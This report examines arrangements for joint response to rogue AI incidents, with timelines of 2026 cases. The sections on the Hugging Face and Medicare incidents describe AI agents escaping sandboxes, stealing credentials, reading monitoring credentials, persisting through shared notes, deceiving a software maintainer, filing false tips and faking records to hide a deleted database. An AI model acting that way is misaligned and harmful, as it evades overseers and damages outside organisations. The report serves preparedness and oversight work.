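# Standing joint-response arrangements for rogue AI emergencies

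## What a joint response would have to do

A standing arrangement for a rogue AI emergency is a set of contacts, rules and powers that companies and governments agree on beforehand and keep ready for use. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its operator's instructions and resists or evades correction. Such a system could threaten several companies or countries at once. They would then have to warn each other, agree on what is happening and act before the damage spreads. Most of the research directly relevant to how they might do this dates from the past year, according to Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026).

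Suppose a developer builds an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) to look for security flaws on a practice network. The developer runs it on computers rented from a cloud provider in another country. The agent escapes the practice network, uses stolen passwords to copy itself to more rented machines, and starts breaking into the control systems of an electricity company in a third country. The electricity company sees intrusions from the cloud provider's addresses, while the cloud provider notices unusual traffic from a paying customer. The developer's logs would explain both, but the developer has no reason yet to look at them.

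Parts of this story are no longer hypothetical. Four leading developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by their agents between July and October 2026, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party, by the count of a security vendor's co-founder in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

### What makes an AI rogue

On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance for organisations that train and test AI agents. The guidance, as reported in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, defines a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits or oversight its operator set. A near-miss is an event that created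 a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. (The agencies write "SI control incident". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order tells federal bodies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.) In a control incident an AI system is the source, though another system may also be the target, as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

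The agencies use "uninstructed" to exclude actions that either the operator or an adversary directed. A criminal might hide commands in a web page that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection, or tamper with the model so that it responds to a secret trigger. In both cases the agencies would count the attack on the electricity company as instructed, and the agent as a hacker's tool.

Unlike a hacker's AI, a rogue AI has nobody directing it whom the police can arrest or a government can deter. But its developer is normally on the responders' side and can hand over records and lend staff.

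In the first hours, though, the electricity company's engineers may see only an intrusion. The TechRadar piece criticises the exclusion of adversarial cases as a blind spot for affected companies. An event can also change partway through. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of the US federal government's readiness, describes a scenario in which a foreign power steals a powerful model, runs it without proper safeguards and then loses control of it. An arrangement that required proof of the AI's independence before anyone could send a warning would delay the response when there was least time to act.

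Loss of control is more serious than a control incident, because no person or organisation can reliably stop or correct the AI system. Gruetzemacher, following the 2026 International AI Safety Report, keeps the term for systems outside anyone's control where regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses it more broadly, for cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. If the developer in the example shuts down the agent within ten minutes and no copy survives, it has had a control incident but not a loss of control. A joint response is for the stage between the two, when the agent has escaped and can still be stopped, but only if several parties act.

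Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial loss of control, where an AI works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental loss of control, where for instance many agents interact faster than anyone can supervise. He recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like trading halts on stock markets, for accidental cases, and an escalating series of deliberate, authorised measures for adversarial ones, because the AI adapts. A rogue AI is an adversarial case, so a single switch is unlikely to be enough, and responders have to know who may authorise the next measure.

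### The principals, and why one of them often cannot act alone

A joint response may need the consent of several principals, meaning the companies, governments or other bodies on whose behalf an AI system or an official acts. Developers hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the agent's records and many of the people who understand it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government "playing catch-up". Cloud providers run the machines and can switch them off. Network operators can block traffic. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems (such as the UK AI Security Institute), can help judge what an escaped agent can do. Governments can give all of these organisations legal orders, though usually only in their own countries, and can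 ask other governments to do the same.

The company under attack also belongs on the list. In the example, it neither built nor hosted the agent, but the others need its consent before they access its systems.

If the cloud provider acts alone and turns off the attacking machine, the agent still has other machines and passwords. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop said that isolating one host may not stop agents because they can reach many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Revoking the agent's credentials would do more, but every company that issued or accepts them would have to act. Reconstructing the whole attack requires both the agent's own record of its steps, which the developer has, and the login records, which the company the agent broke into has.

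Borders add a legal problem. Gruetzemacher points out that an incident may begin in one state while the AI system entrenches itself around the world. To stop it, countries would then have to either coordinate or violate each other's sovereignty unilaterally.

### Seven steps

NIST's older cycle for computer incidents runs from preparation through detection and analysis to containment, eradication and recovery, followed by a review. It suits an organisation dealing with its own systems, where one manager may be able to declare an emergency and decide how to respond in a single phone call. When companies and countries have to act together, declaring the emergency and deciding how to respond are separate steps, and possibly the slowest ones, so this report divides the response into more steps than NIST does.

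| Step | What has to happen | Standing arrangement that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Somebody notices activity that no operator ordered | Incident reporting, including near-misses |
| Confirm | The parties establish that an AI agent is the source, which one it is and where it runs | Incident reporting; named contacts who can exchange logs |
| Declare | Someone with the standing to do so starts the joint response | Thresholds written into the response protocol |
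| Notify | A warning reaches everyone in danger and everyone whose help the response needs | Reporting channels for companies; hotlines for governments |
| Decide | The principals choose measures and consent to them | Response protocol with a quorum; pre-delegated authority |
| Contain | Operators cut the agent off | Response protocol; pre-delegated authority |
| Stand down | The parties agree that the threat is over and restore services | Conditions for ending, written into the response protocol |

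In the example, the electricity company detects the intrusion, and the cloud provider and the developer confirm from their logs that an agent is behind it. The next step is the emergency declaration, the formal decision that an incident is serious enough to start the joint response. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for this decision. Notification means telling another party that an incident has happened or is under way. Governments may notify each other over a hotline, a dedicated link for use in a crisis.

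The decision to act can be delayed if every principal has to sign off first, since one of them may be asleep or waiting for its lawyers. A quorum reduces this delay by setting how many parties must agree before the group can act. Pre-delegated authority goes further by giving a named person, body or system advance permission to take specified actions under specified conditions. The response protocol combines these arrangements in an agreed list of who does what once an emergency begins. Containment is whatever stops the agent from spreading or acting further, such as revoking its access or shutting down the computers it runs on.

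Gruetzemacher gives a good reason to treat standing down as a separate step. A contained AI may have left dormant copies on scattered devices, and if the parties lift containment before dealing with them, the emergency could start again.

The order is not rigid, and a sensible engineer will call the cloud provider long before anyone declares an emergency. Some of the arrangements also operate outside emergencies. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, which is continuous and meant for learning and prevention, from incident reporting, which formally notifies a designated authority about a particular event.

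### Why obedient AI systems still need agreed rules

By the time a rogue AI crosses borders, rival governments and companies may have AI systems that are as capable as the rogue and follow instructions. Each side could then use its systems against the rogue. Gruetzemacher puts "countermeasure AI deployment" among the mildest responses to an adversarial incident, but his framework leaves out geopolitics, which is most of the difficulty when the responders are rivals.

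An AI's obedience to its own principal does little to reassure that principal's rivals. If American agents enter Chinese data centres to delete copies of the rogue, Chinese defenders will see foreign AI agents breaking in, which looks much the same as an intrusion by the rogue. The defenders cannot easily check that the agents are only deleting copies, and an intelligence service might well be tempted to leave a backdoor. The two sides' agents could also interfere with each other, for example if one wiped a machine that the other was monitoring to trace the remaining copies. Because both would be working at machine speed, the response itself could cause an accidental loss of control.

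The agents also cannot settle matters among themselves, because an agent that keeps to its limits will not open its principal's network to an outsider without approval. People must therefore approve every joint step, which removes much of the speed that made the agents attractive. Rules agreed beforehand could set out which agents may enter which systems, how they identify themselves, what they may delete and who can call them off. This is an argument from incentives, and experience may complicate it, but it suggests that better-behaved AI would still leave much of the coordination to be done.

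### The case for preparing in advance

In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues described three scenarios (loss of control, theft of a powerful model, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons) and asked how the US government would learn of each and what it could do. In the loss-of-control scenario, a company hands much of its research to an AI system that speeds the work up tenfold. Within days to months, the system is far more capable than the people supervising it.

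The failures they describe are mundane. Worried employees notice the signs early but do not know whom to tell. A government staffer who hears of the danger may not know where to report it, and a senior official may not see why software that does AI research is a matter of national security. The rules at the time required developers to report safety test results, but not a worrying ability that staff noticed outside a formal test.

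The study prescribes three steps for the first 48 hours, which are to halt the system's development, secure its weights, and convene AI and security experts. These steps go faster if officials already know whom to call, so the study's ten recommendations include a tip line with staff who can recognise an AI emergency, plans with explicit triggers, regular drills, and contact details for the right people at AI companies and computing providers.

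Three arguments support the programme: officials need not work out how likely each threat is, they can prepare without affecting innovation, and they can borrow from fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, which already prepare for threats whose form is unknown. The argument about innovation is the weakest, because it holds for phone lists and drills but less obviously for two of the study's other recommendations, auditors inside AI companies and compulsory security for model weights, which would place some burden on developers.

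The international case came two months later, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, appear among the signatories on the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who attended the meeting in Venice, put the problem as a question about the day someone detects models that improve themselves: "who are you going to call?" (Portside carries the interview.)

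IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks each state to set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents at home. These authorities should then draw up a "global contingency plan" together. This sequence makes sense, since a government that cannot order a shutdown at home has little to offer in a joint one. The statement also calls for an international body to convene the authorities, and for commitments on model registration, incident reporting and tripwires. It asks states to agree on these measures whatever the pace of AI development. It also calls for research into how states could verify each other's safety claims, which rivals would need before they let each other's agents in.

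The statement binds no state and does not specify who would make the decision in an emergency, or how quickly. In early 2026, The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) still described preparedness for severe AI risks as inadequate.

### Can anyone plan for a system that does not exist yet?

The main objection is that plans for unknown systems may not fit them. Wasil and colleagues concede that real events never match a scenario perfectly. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use, and that containment may fail if an AI gains significant resources before anyone notices. NIST's report on its 2026 workshop concludes that response cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, as quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A rogue AI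 could also have read the plan, a problem that does not arise in planning for floods.

Much of a standing arrangement describes the responders, and those details don't depend on how the AI works. They include the phone number of the cloud provider's duty officer and a regulator's power to order a shutdown. It is also fairly safe to assume that the AI needs computers, networks and electricity. Gruetzemacher builds his containment measures around such dependencies, which an AI cannot escape merely by knowing that people will target them. NIST took the likely fracture as a reason to update its guidance.

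This reply works well for contacts, powers and voting rules, but less well for technical measures, which may be out of date within a model generation or two. It doesn't help when regaining control is impossible, a case in which Gruetzemacher sees no role for a response plan and argues for hardening infrastructure beforehand. Even a plan that suits the system can be too slow. Wasil and colleagues supposed that the government might have only days or weeks to respond, while participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

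## How fast a rogue AI could act, and how fast people have responded

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents went from their first command on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to work out that the agents were its own. The timelines of this and other 2026 incidents show how fast AI agents acted, how fast people responded, and which steps of the response lost the most time.

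### An attack measured in hours

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs the test in a sandbox, a closed environment supposed to have no open route to the internet, and switches off some safeguards to see the model's full abilities. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, gives the time of each stage in UTC.

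Agents had already found a way online in May. In early July their activity crashed an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and OpenAI rebuilt it with the known loopholes closed. The company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at six minutes past midnight on 8 July.

They then looked for places that might hold the answers to the test, and Hugging Face seemed a likely one. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' access credentials in a public dataset there. The main events of 11 July were these:

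- 04:35: An agent uploads a booby-trapped dataset to Hugging Face.
- 04:38: A Hugging Face server opens the dataset and returns its own internal settings.
- 05:04: Hugging Face's production credentials appear on a message board that the agents share.
- 16:07: An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server.
- 17:58: Several servers are now answering the agents.
- Around midnight: An agent has an administrator's view of a whole cluster.

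By early on 12 July, agents could also start programs of their own on other clusters.

The agents completed individual actions in minutes, but took eleven hours to get from the stolen credentials to the first command, while they worked out how to go from reading files to running programs. After that, they spread to more servers in under two hours and installed a small program that checked for new orders every five seconds. The hard steps therefore determined the overall speed, and a more skilled system might have completed them much sooner.

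The number of agents also helped the attack. Thousands found a way out of the sandbox and hundreds joined the attack, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Agents used the message board to share the credentials and tricks they found so that others could reuse them, which means that locking out one agent achieves little if it has already shared what it learned.

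### How close the agents came to copying themselves

A joint response becomes much harder if an AI can copy itself onto computers that its developer does not control. To do this, it would need to get out of the developer's systems, use credentials or money to obtain other computers, run its own weights on them, and survive attempts to remove it.

OpenAI's agents managed versions of the first three. They got out, used other people's credentials to run programs on Hugging Face's servers, and took over an application that a customer had hosted on Modal, a cloud computing service. As for surviving a clean-up, on 19 July agents running on a different model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in an internal store, and used them to regain administrator access without any of the agents' programs having to keep running in the meantime.

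The last part is missing from the timeline. The models were running in OpenAI's own test environment, and the programs on Hugging Face's servers only ran commands from the models. OpenAI could therefore stop the models by ending its test runs. If copies had been running elsewhere, OpenAI would have needed other companies to find and shut them down.

Copying weights is also harder than stealing passwords. A large model's weights are a very large file, and running them takes expensive specialised chips, so a cloud provider could notice either the transfer or the chip use. The agents in the July attack showed many of the skills that self-replication requires, but the attack doesn't show how long the most important step, copying the weights, would take.

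### What tests leave out

The UK AI Security Institute discovered similar behaviour by accident. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. It had been testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access deliberately allowed and the filters that block malicious activity switched off. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across ten of the 122 runs. The institute traced 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

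One agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and used fake identities to win over its maintainer. An agent also left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Other agents found the notes and used them. This crude form of persistence worked without any agent copying itself.

The rate of about 8% is specific to that set-up. The tasks were close to impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards unusual methods, and nobody had told them to avoid tricking people. Anthropic's figures come from different conditions and are lower. Its Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape or tamper with a sandbox in 1.5% of runs on tasks that it could not solve otherwise, and a search of 141,006 earlier evaluation runs found three incidents in which Claude had hacked a real company. Both figures appear in Tom's Hardware's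 *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. They show how often agents misbehave but don't measure how fast they act.

A time measured on a sealed practice network can also be too short or too long. Usually nobody is defending the network, so an agent can act conspicuously without being locked out, which makes it faster than it would be against a real target. But the network contains only what its designers put there, and an agent on the real internet could save time by using leaked passwords and free services. OpenAI's agents started at Hugging Face with credentials that users had left in public, and they relayed some of their requests through a website that takes screenshots, which a test designer would probably not think to include.

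The institute said it could not be certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, which also makes it harder to infer their intent from tests.

### Nine days to find the source

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks before the crash in July. Around 26 May an internal team noticed that an agent was using the message board and that agents had gone online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents that were using the software server as a message board and a stepping stone into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the crash, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see what it meant. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight,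 some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face, the victim, responded more quickly. A Chinese model whose weights anyone can download helped it end the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and said it had told law enforcement. It did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data.

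OpenAI found the answer after an alert about something else. By 19 July agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and at 12:03 a monitoring tool detected unusual activity. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took control of a host machine. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved the exercise it had been set.

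On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online, and asked Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face had already changed two of them after its own investigation, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server. As with the electricity company and the developer in the earlier example, each company had only part of the information. Once they shared it, they matched their findings in less than a day.

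OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. It had stopped all known work with that family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, reviewed the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The times for the response on 19 and 20 July therefore come largely from OpenAI's own account.

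### An alarm that worked and a stop that did not

In August OpenAI announced tighter security and monitoring for its sandboxes. On 20 September an agent got out again, and this time people knew within minutes.

The agent was being trained on a search task, to identify a person from clues about a blog post. It had a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the live one. When its searches failed, it found that the environment's DNS resolver (the service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name) could reach the public internet. It used the resolver to send questions to an outside chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France, it sent 18 more. In four of those, it asked for ways to search the web, fetch pages or open a tunnel to the outside.

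*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report, says this failure led to confusion about whether anyone should have stopped the run. Staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

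OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, which seems fair given what the agent did. The response time is more worrying. About nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert, and OpenAI was running the agent in its own training environment, with no foreign government or rival company to consult. A joint response would add the time needed to get the other parties' approval.

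The full extent of that weekend's activity is also uncertain. Transluce, an AI research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about this when Kahn wrote.

### Weeks in the logs, then days in an inbox

Early on the morning of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament show what happened next, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* presents them in order.

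OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after looking back through billions of evaluation and training runs. That was up to 54 days after the event. At least 29 more days passed before the company emailed Services Australia, at 2:42 in the morning on 10 September. (The widely reported figure of 84 days counts from 18 June, the date of the breach in the United States.)

The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, and it tended to attract hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency's cybersecurity team opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, on a Friday afternoon, and began checking the claim on Monday. The agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre on the fifth day. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator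 and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it on the ninth day.

OpenAI had described the matter as a "security vulnerability", which may have made it look like a routine tip. It had also found no evidence that the agent kept any access or saw patients' records, so neither side had reason to think they needed to act within hours. The same people would probably respond faster in an acknowledged emergency. But an agency may not learn of an emergency if nobody is watching the right mailbox.

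OpenAI is still looking for older cases. By early October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on an AI-assisted search of 50 petabytes of records and had notified over 100 organisations, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*.

Anthropic's cases follow a similar pattern. In July, a model it was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Another model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government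 and disclosed it in October. The August applications suggest that nobody had caught the May ones, or at least that nobody had fixed the cause.

### Where the time went

| Case (2026) | Detecting | Attributing | Notifying | Stopping | Delay that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face: during the attack. OpenAI: 8 days after the first command | 9 days after the attack began | Same day | Hugging Face: 2 days after detecting it. OpenAI: began 5.5 hours after its alert | Attributing for Hugging Face; detecting for OpenAI |
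| OpenAI training run, 20 September | 12 minutes, plus 3 for a person to acknowledge | Immediate | Public report after 5 days | About 2.5 hours after the alert | Stopping |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | Up to 54 days | Immediate, from OpenAI's own records | At least 29 days to the first email, then 9 to the prime minister's office | Over before anyone noticed | Detecting, then notifying |
| False police tip, July | About 2 months | Immediate, from Anthropic's own records | Days | Over before anyone noticed | Detecting |
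| Visa applications, May and August | By October at the latest | Immediate, from Anthropic's own records | By October | Applications continued into August | Probably detecting |

Attribution was slow only in the Hugging Face incident, where the victim noticed the attack before the developer did. A developer that finds an incident in its own logs knows immediately whose agent it was. Hugging Face was therefore slow to attribute the attack largely because OpenAI was slow to detect it. Better detection by the developer would shorten both delays, but a legal reporting deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident would not.

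Someone has to decide which alarms matter, so more alarms alone will not solve the problem. OpenAI's staff investigated the June alert and let the test continue. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in September, most of which had caused no real-world harm. A duty officer who sees many harmless escapes may react slowly to the next one.

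Manifold Security compiled a larger sample of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median delay was longer, at 70 days, but it was measured to a different event, from the first action to disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Manifold sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious.

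Even if the 70-day figure is right, it cannot be used to estimate how long a threatened party would wait for a private warning, because it measures the time to public disclosure. OpenAI had emailed Services Australia before the public heard about the Medicare breach, and a company may have good reason to delay a public report until the affected organisation has fixed the vulnerability. The ledger could also understate the time to disclosure, since it cannot include incidents that nobody has disclosed yet.

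### Would it be minutes or days?

One view is that a capable rogue AI would act within minutes, before people could do anything useful. Parts of the 2026 record support this. Hugging Face's server exposed its internal settings three minutes after the upload, and the control program received new orders every five seconds. On 20 September the agent received its first response from outside about 12 minutes before any alarm. Experts also doubt that a kill switch would work quickly. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan, a large model may be running in many countries at once, on computers arranged so that no single failure takes it offline, and some of those computers may be outside the developer's control.

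The opposing view is that the need for computing power and access, along with human defenders, would slow a rogue AI down. The same attack also supports this view, because the agents were stuck for eleven hours between one stage and the next, many of their attempts failed, and Hugging Face removed them in two days. They also depended on OpenAI's computers throughout. To run elsewhere, an AI would have to find suitable machines and keep using them without the owner noticing.

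The two views are partly about different stages of an attack. Stealing a password or reading a file takes minutes, taking over a company's servers took most of a day, and becoming established on computers around the world would presumably take longer. The first stage is too fast for any meeting, so only automatic measures can help. People have a chance to intervene in the later stages if they start early.

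The disagreement matters less than it seems for designing a standing arrangement, because the longest delays are too long on either view. On the slower view, responders have the 13 hours that the agents took at Hugging Face. OpenAI's two and a half hours in September would fit, and so would its five and a half hours in July if they had started when the attack did. The nine days it took to find the source would not fit, nor would the day and a half that the email to Services Australia went unread. On the faster view, even two and a half hours would be too long.

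### A more capable or more hostile system

None of these agents set out to defeat the people responsible for them. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test. They kept their message board on a server where responders could find it, and their activity crashed that server. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits the Hugging Face case if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than a model developing malicious goals of its own. Another expert in the same article said that the agent had invented no wholly new method of hacking; its strength was in combining several security weaknesses and persisting.

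An AI trying to avoid shutdown might leave the benchmark alone and target the monitoring system first, since the agents of 19 July had already read its credentials. It might also take its time, for example by quietly copying itself for a month, which would make it more dangerous even though it would look slow on timelines like the ones above.

The sample is also biased, because it includes only incidents that people have found. Agents that leave notes and trip alarms are more likely to get caught, and OpenAI was still finding new cases in its records months after the events. The detection times are therefore probably too short, even for current agents. The attack times may overstate how long a better model would need, since it could cut the eleven hours these agents spent looking for a way to run their first command.

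## Deciding that an emergency has begun

OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, but nobody connected them in time. To turn scattered signs into an emergency declaration, a standing arrangement needs a list of signs to watch for, a way to confirm them, a scale of severity, and a named person or body to make the declaration. The AI may already have spread if the declaration comes too late, but declaring emergencies too often may lead the people whose help is needed to stop taking the calls seriously.

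### Seven warning signs

During the Cold War, intelligence agencies wanted to know about a missile launch or a troop build-up before it became an attack. They listed the preparations an enemy would probably have to make, and watched for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applies this method to AI. It proposes seven indicators, which it defines as behaviours that could, in theory, signal progress towards a loss of control. It defines an indication as documented evidence that one of these behaviours has occurred.

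| Indicator | What the AI does | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues goals of its own while appearing to comply | Missing or inconsistent reasoning records; invented explanations |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users, or enlists people or other AI systems to get around controls | Behaviour that varies with how easily the target gives way |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by misstating or omitting key facts | Answers that differ between tests and real use |
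| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors; a return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions or outside help beyond its limits | Unusual network connections or permission requests; attempts to export data |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a wrong goal that looked right in training | Poor results in new settings; harmful ways of completing a task |
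| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less truthful or less safe in use | Unlogged changes to the model |

Unauthorised resource acquisition is probably the most useful of these for a joint response, because outsiders can see it. In the running example, the electricity company and the cloud provider would both notice strange connections, whereas only the developer could compare the agent's reasoning records. But access records can miss a lot. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that an agent may be allowed to use a tool without being allowed every use of it. For example, a research agent might be free to read a project's code but not to contact its maintainer.

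Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that all seven behaviours have already appeared, both in experiments and in products. One indicator therefore can't be enough to declare an emergency, and several may not be either. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the loss, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The researchers see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this behaviour, but they also describe the event as isolated and quickly contained.

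Their scale of warning levels has a similar problem. It is better suited to tracking the general state of the technology than to helping a duty officer judge how serious a single incident is. The scale runs from 0 (no indicators anywhere) through 1 (indications only in research) and 2 (isolated incidents in real use) to 3 (several incidents with a consistent pattern). Level 4 combines widespread incidents with three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The deleted database would meet every part of the level 4 description except "widespread". At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures don't work, so it is too late to begin a joint response.

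Gruetzemacher comes closer to what the duty officer needs, because he ties three severity classes to particular responses. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, scores 44 cases on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how hard it tried to hide this. Both scores help to rank incidents afterwards, but during an incident responders would also need to know whether the agent is still running and whether anyone can stop it.

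### The American guidance of October 2026

The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October covers confirmation in much more detail. The NSA lists it as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. Its ten practices are mainly for highly capable agents that work on long tasks with little supervision.

A control incident can involve a breach of explicit or implicit limits, so a developer can't excuse an agent's action merely because nobody thought to forbid it. National Law Review's examples go beyond hacking and include moving physical machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders, and making unapproved payments. If the agent in the running example had found a way out of its practice network but a firewall had stopped it, that would probably count as a near-miss.

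The agencies' exclusion of attacker-directed actions makes sense for research into why agents misbehave, but it is hard to apply during an incident. Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that an expert at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, objected that investigators often don't know an agent's intent at the time and have only an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions. An emergency declaration should therefore rest on facts like these.

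Developers should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their set-up. Each agent should have only the access its task requires, run on single-use computers where possible, and reach the internet only through a monitored gateway with a list of approved addresses. NIST, NSA and CISA single out any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. Developers should also score the severity of incidents, hold drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

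**What to monitor.** For each agent, developers should define what it may do and then monitor the model, the software around it, the machines and the network. They should also place canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an escaped agent touches them. These alarms should seldom be false, since hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to touch a decoy. The agencies expect agents to attack the monitors, so developers should keep the monitors out of the agents' reach and test them with mock attacks. TechRadar's columnist objects that this list of things to monitor omits identity records, such as the access tokens an agent uses on other companies' systems. These records are especially useful for confirming an incident because the agent doesn't write them.

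After an incident, developers should keep the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, the test environment and the logs, as far as the investigation needs them. The logs should be time-stamped and hard to tamper with, and should include actions that the agent attempted but the system rejected. People should verify the key facts, and developers should cross-check them with models from a different family, presumably because a closely related model could share the rogue model's faults. These records matter more than they would for ordinary software because an AI system may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident, as participants in NIST's May workshop noted, according to ExecutiveGov.

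Before restarting, developers should rebuild from verified versions, fix or report the weaknesses the agent exploited, and check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. They should then test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's steps. They should document the decision to restart and the remaining risk. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reward the behaviour that caused it or teach the model to hide it better.

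The agencies also ask developers to adopt shutdown policies that cover misbehaviour, monitor failures and tampering, and to notify affected parties and the government. A developer that did all this could confirm an incident much faster than OpenAI did in July. It would still have to judge which incidents justify urgently alerting another company's engineers or a foreign government, because the two definitions separate incidents from near-misses but don't say when an incident becomes an emergency.

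### The missing threshold

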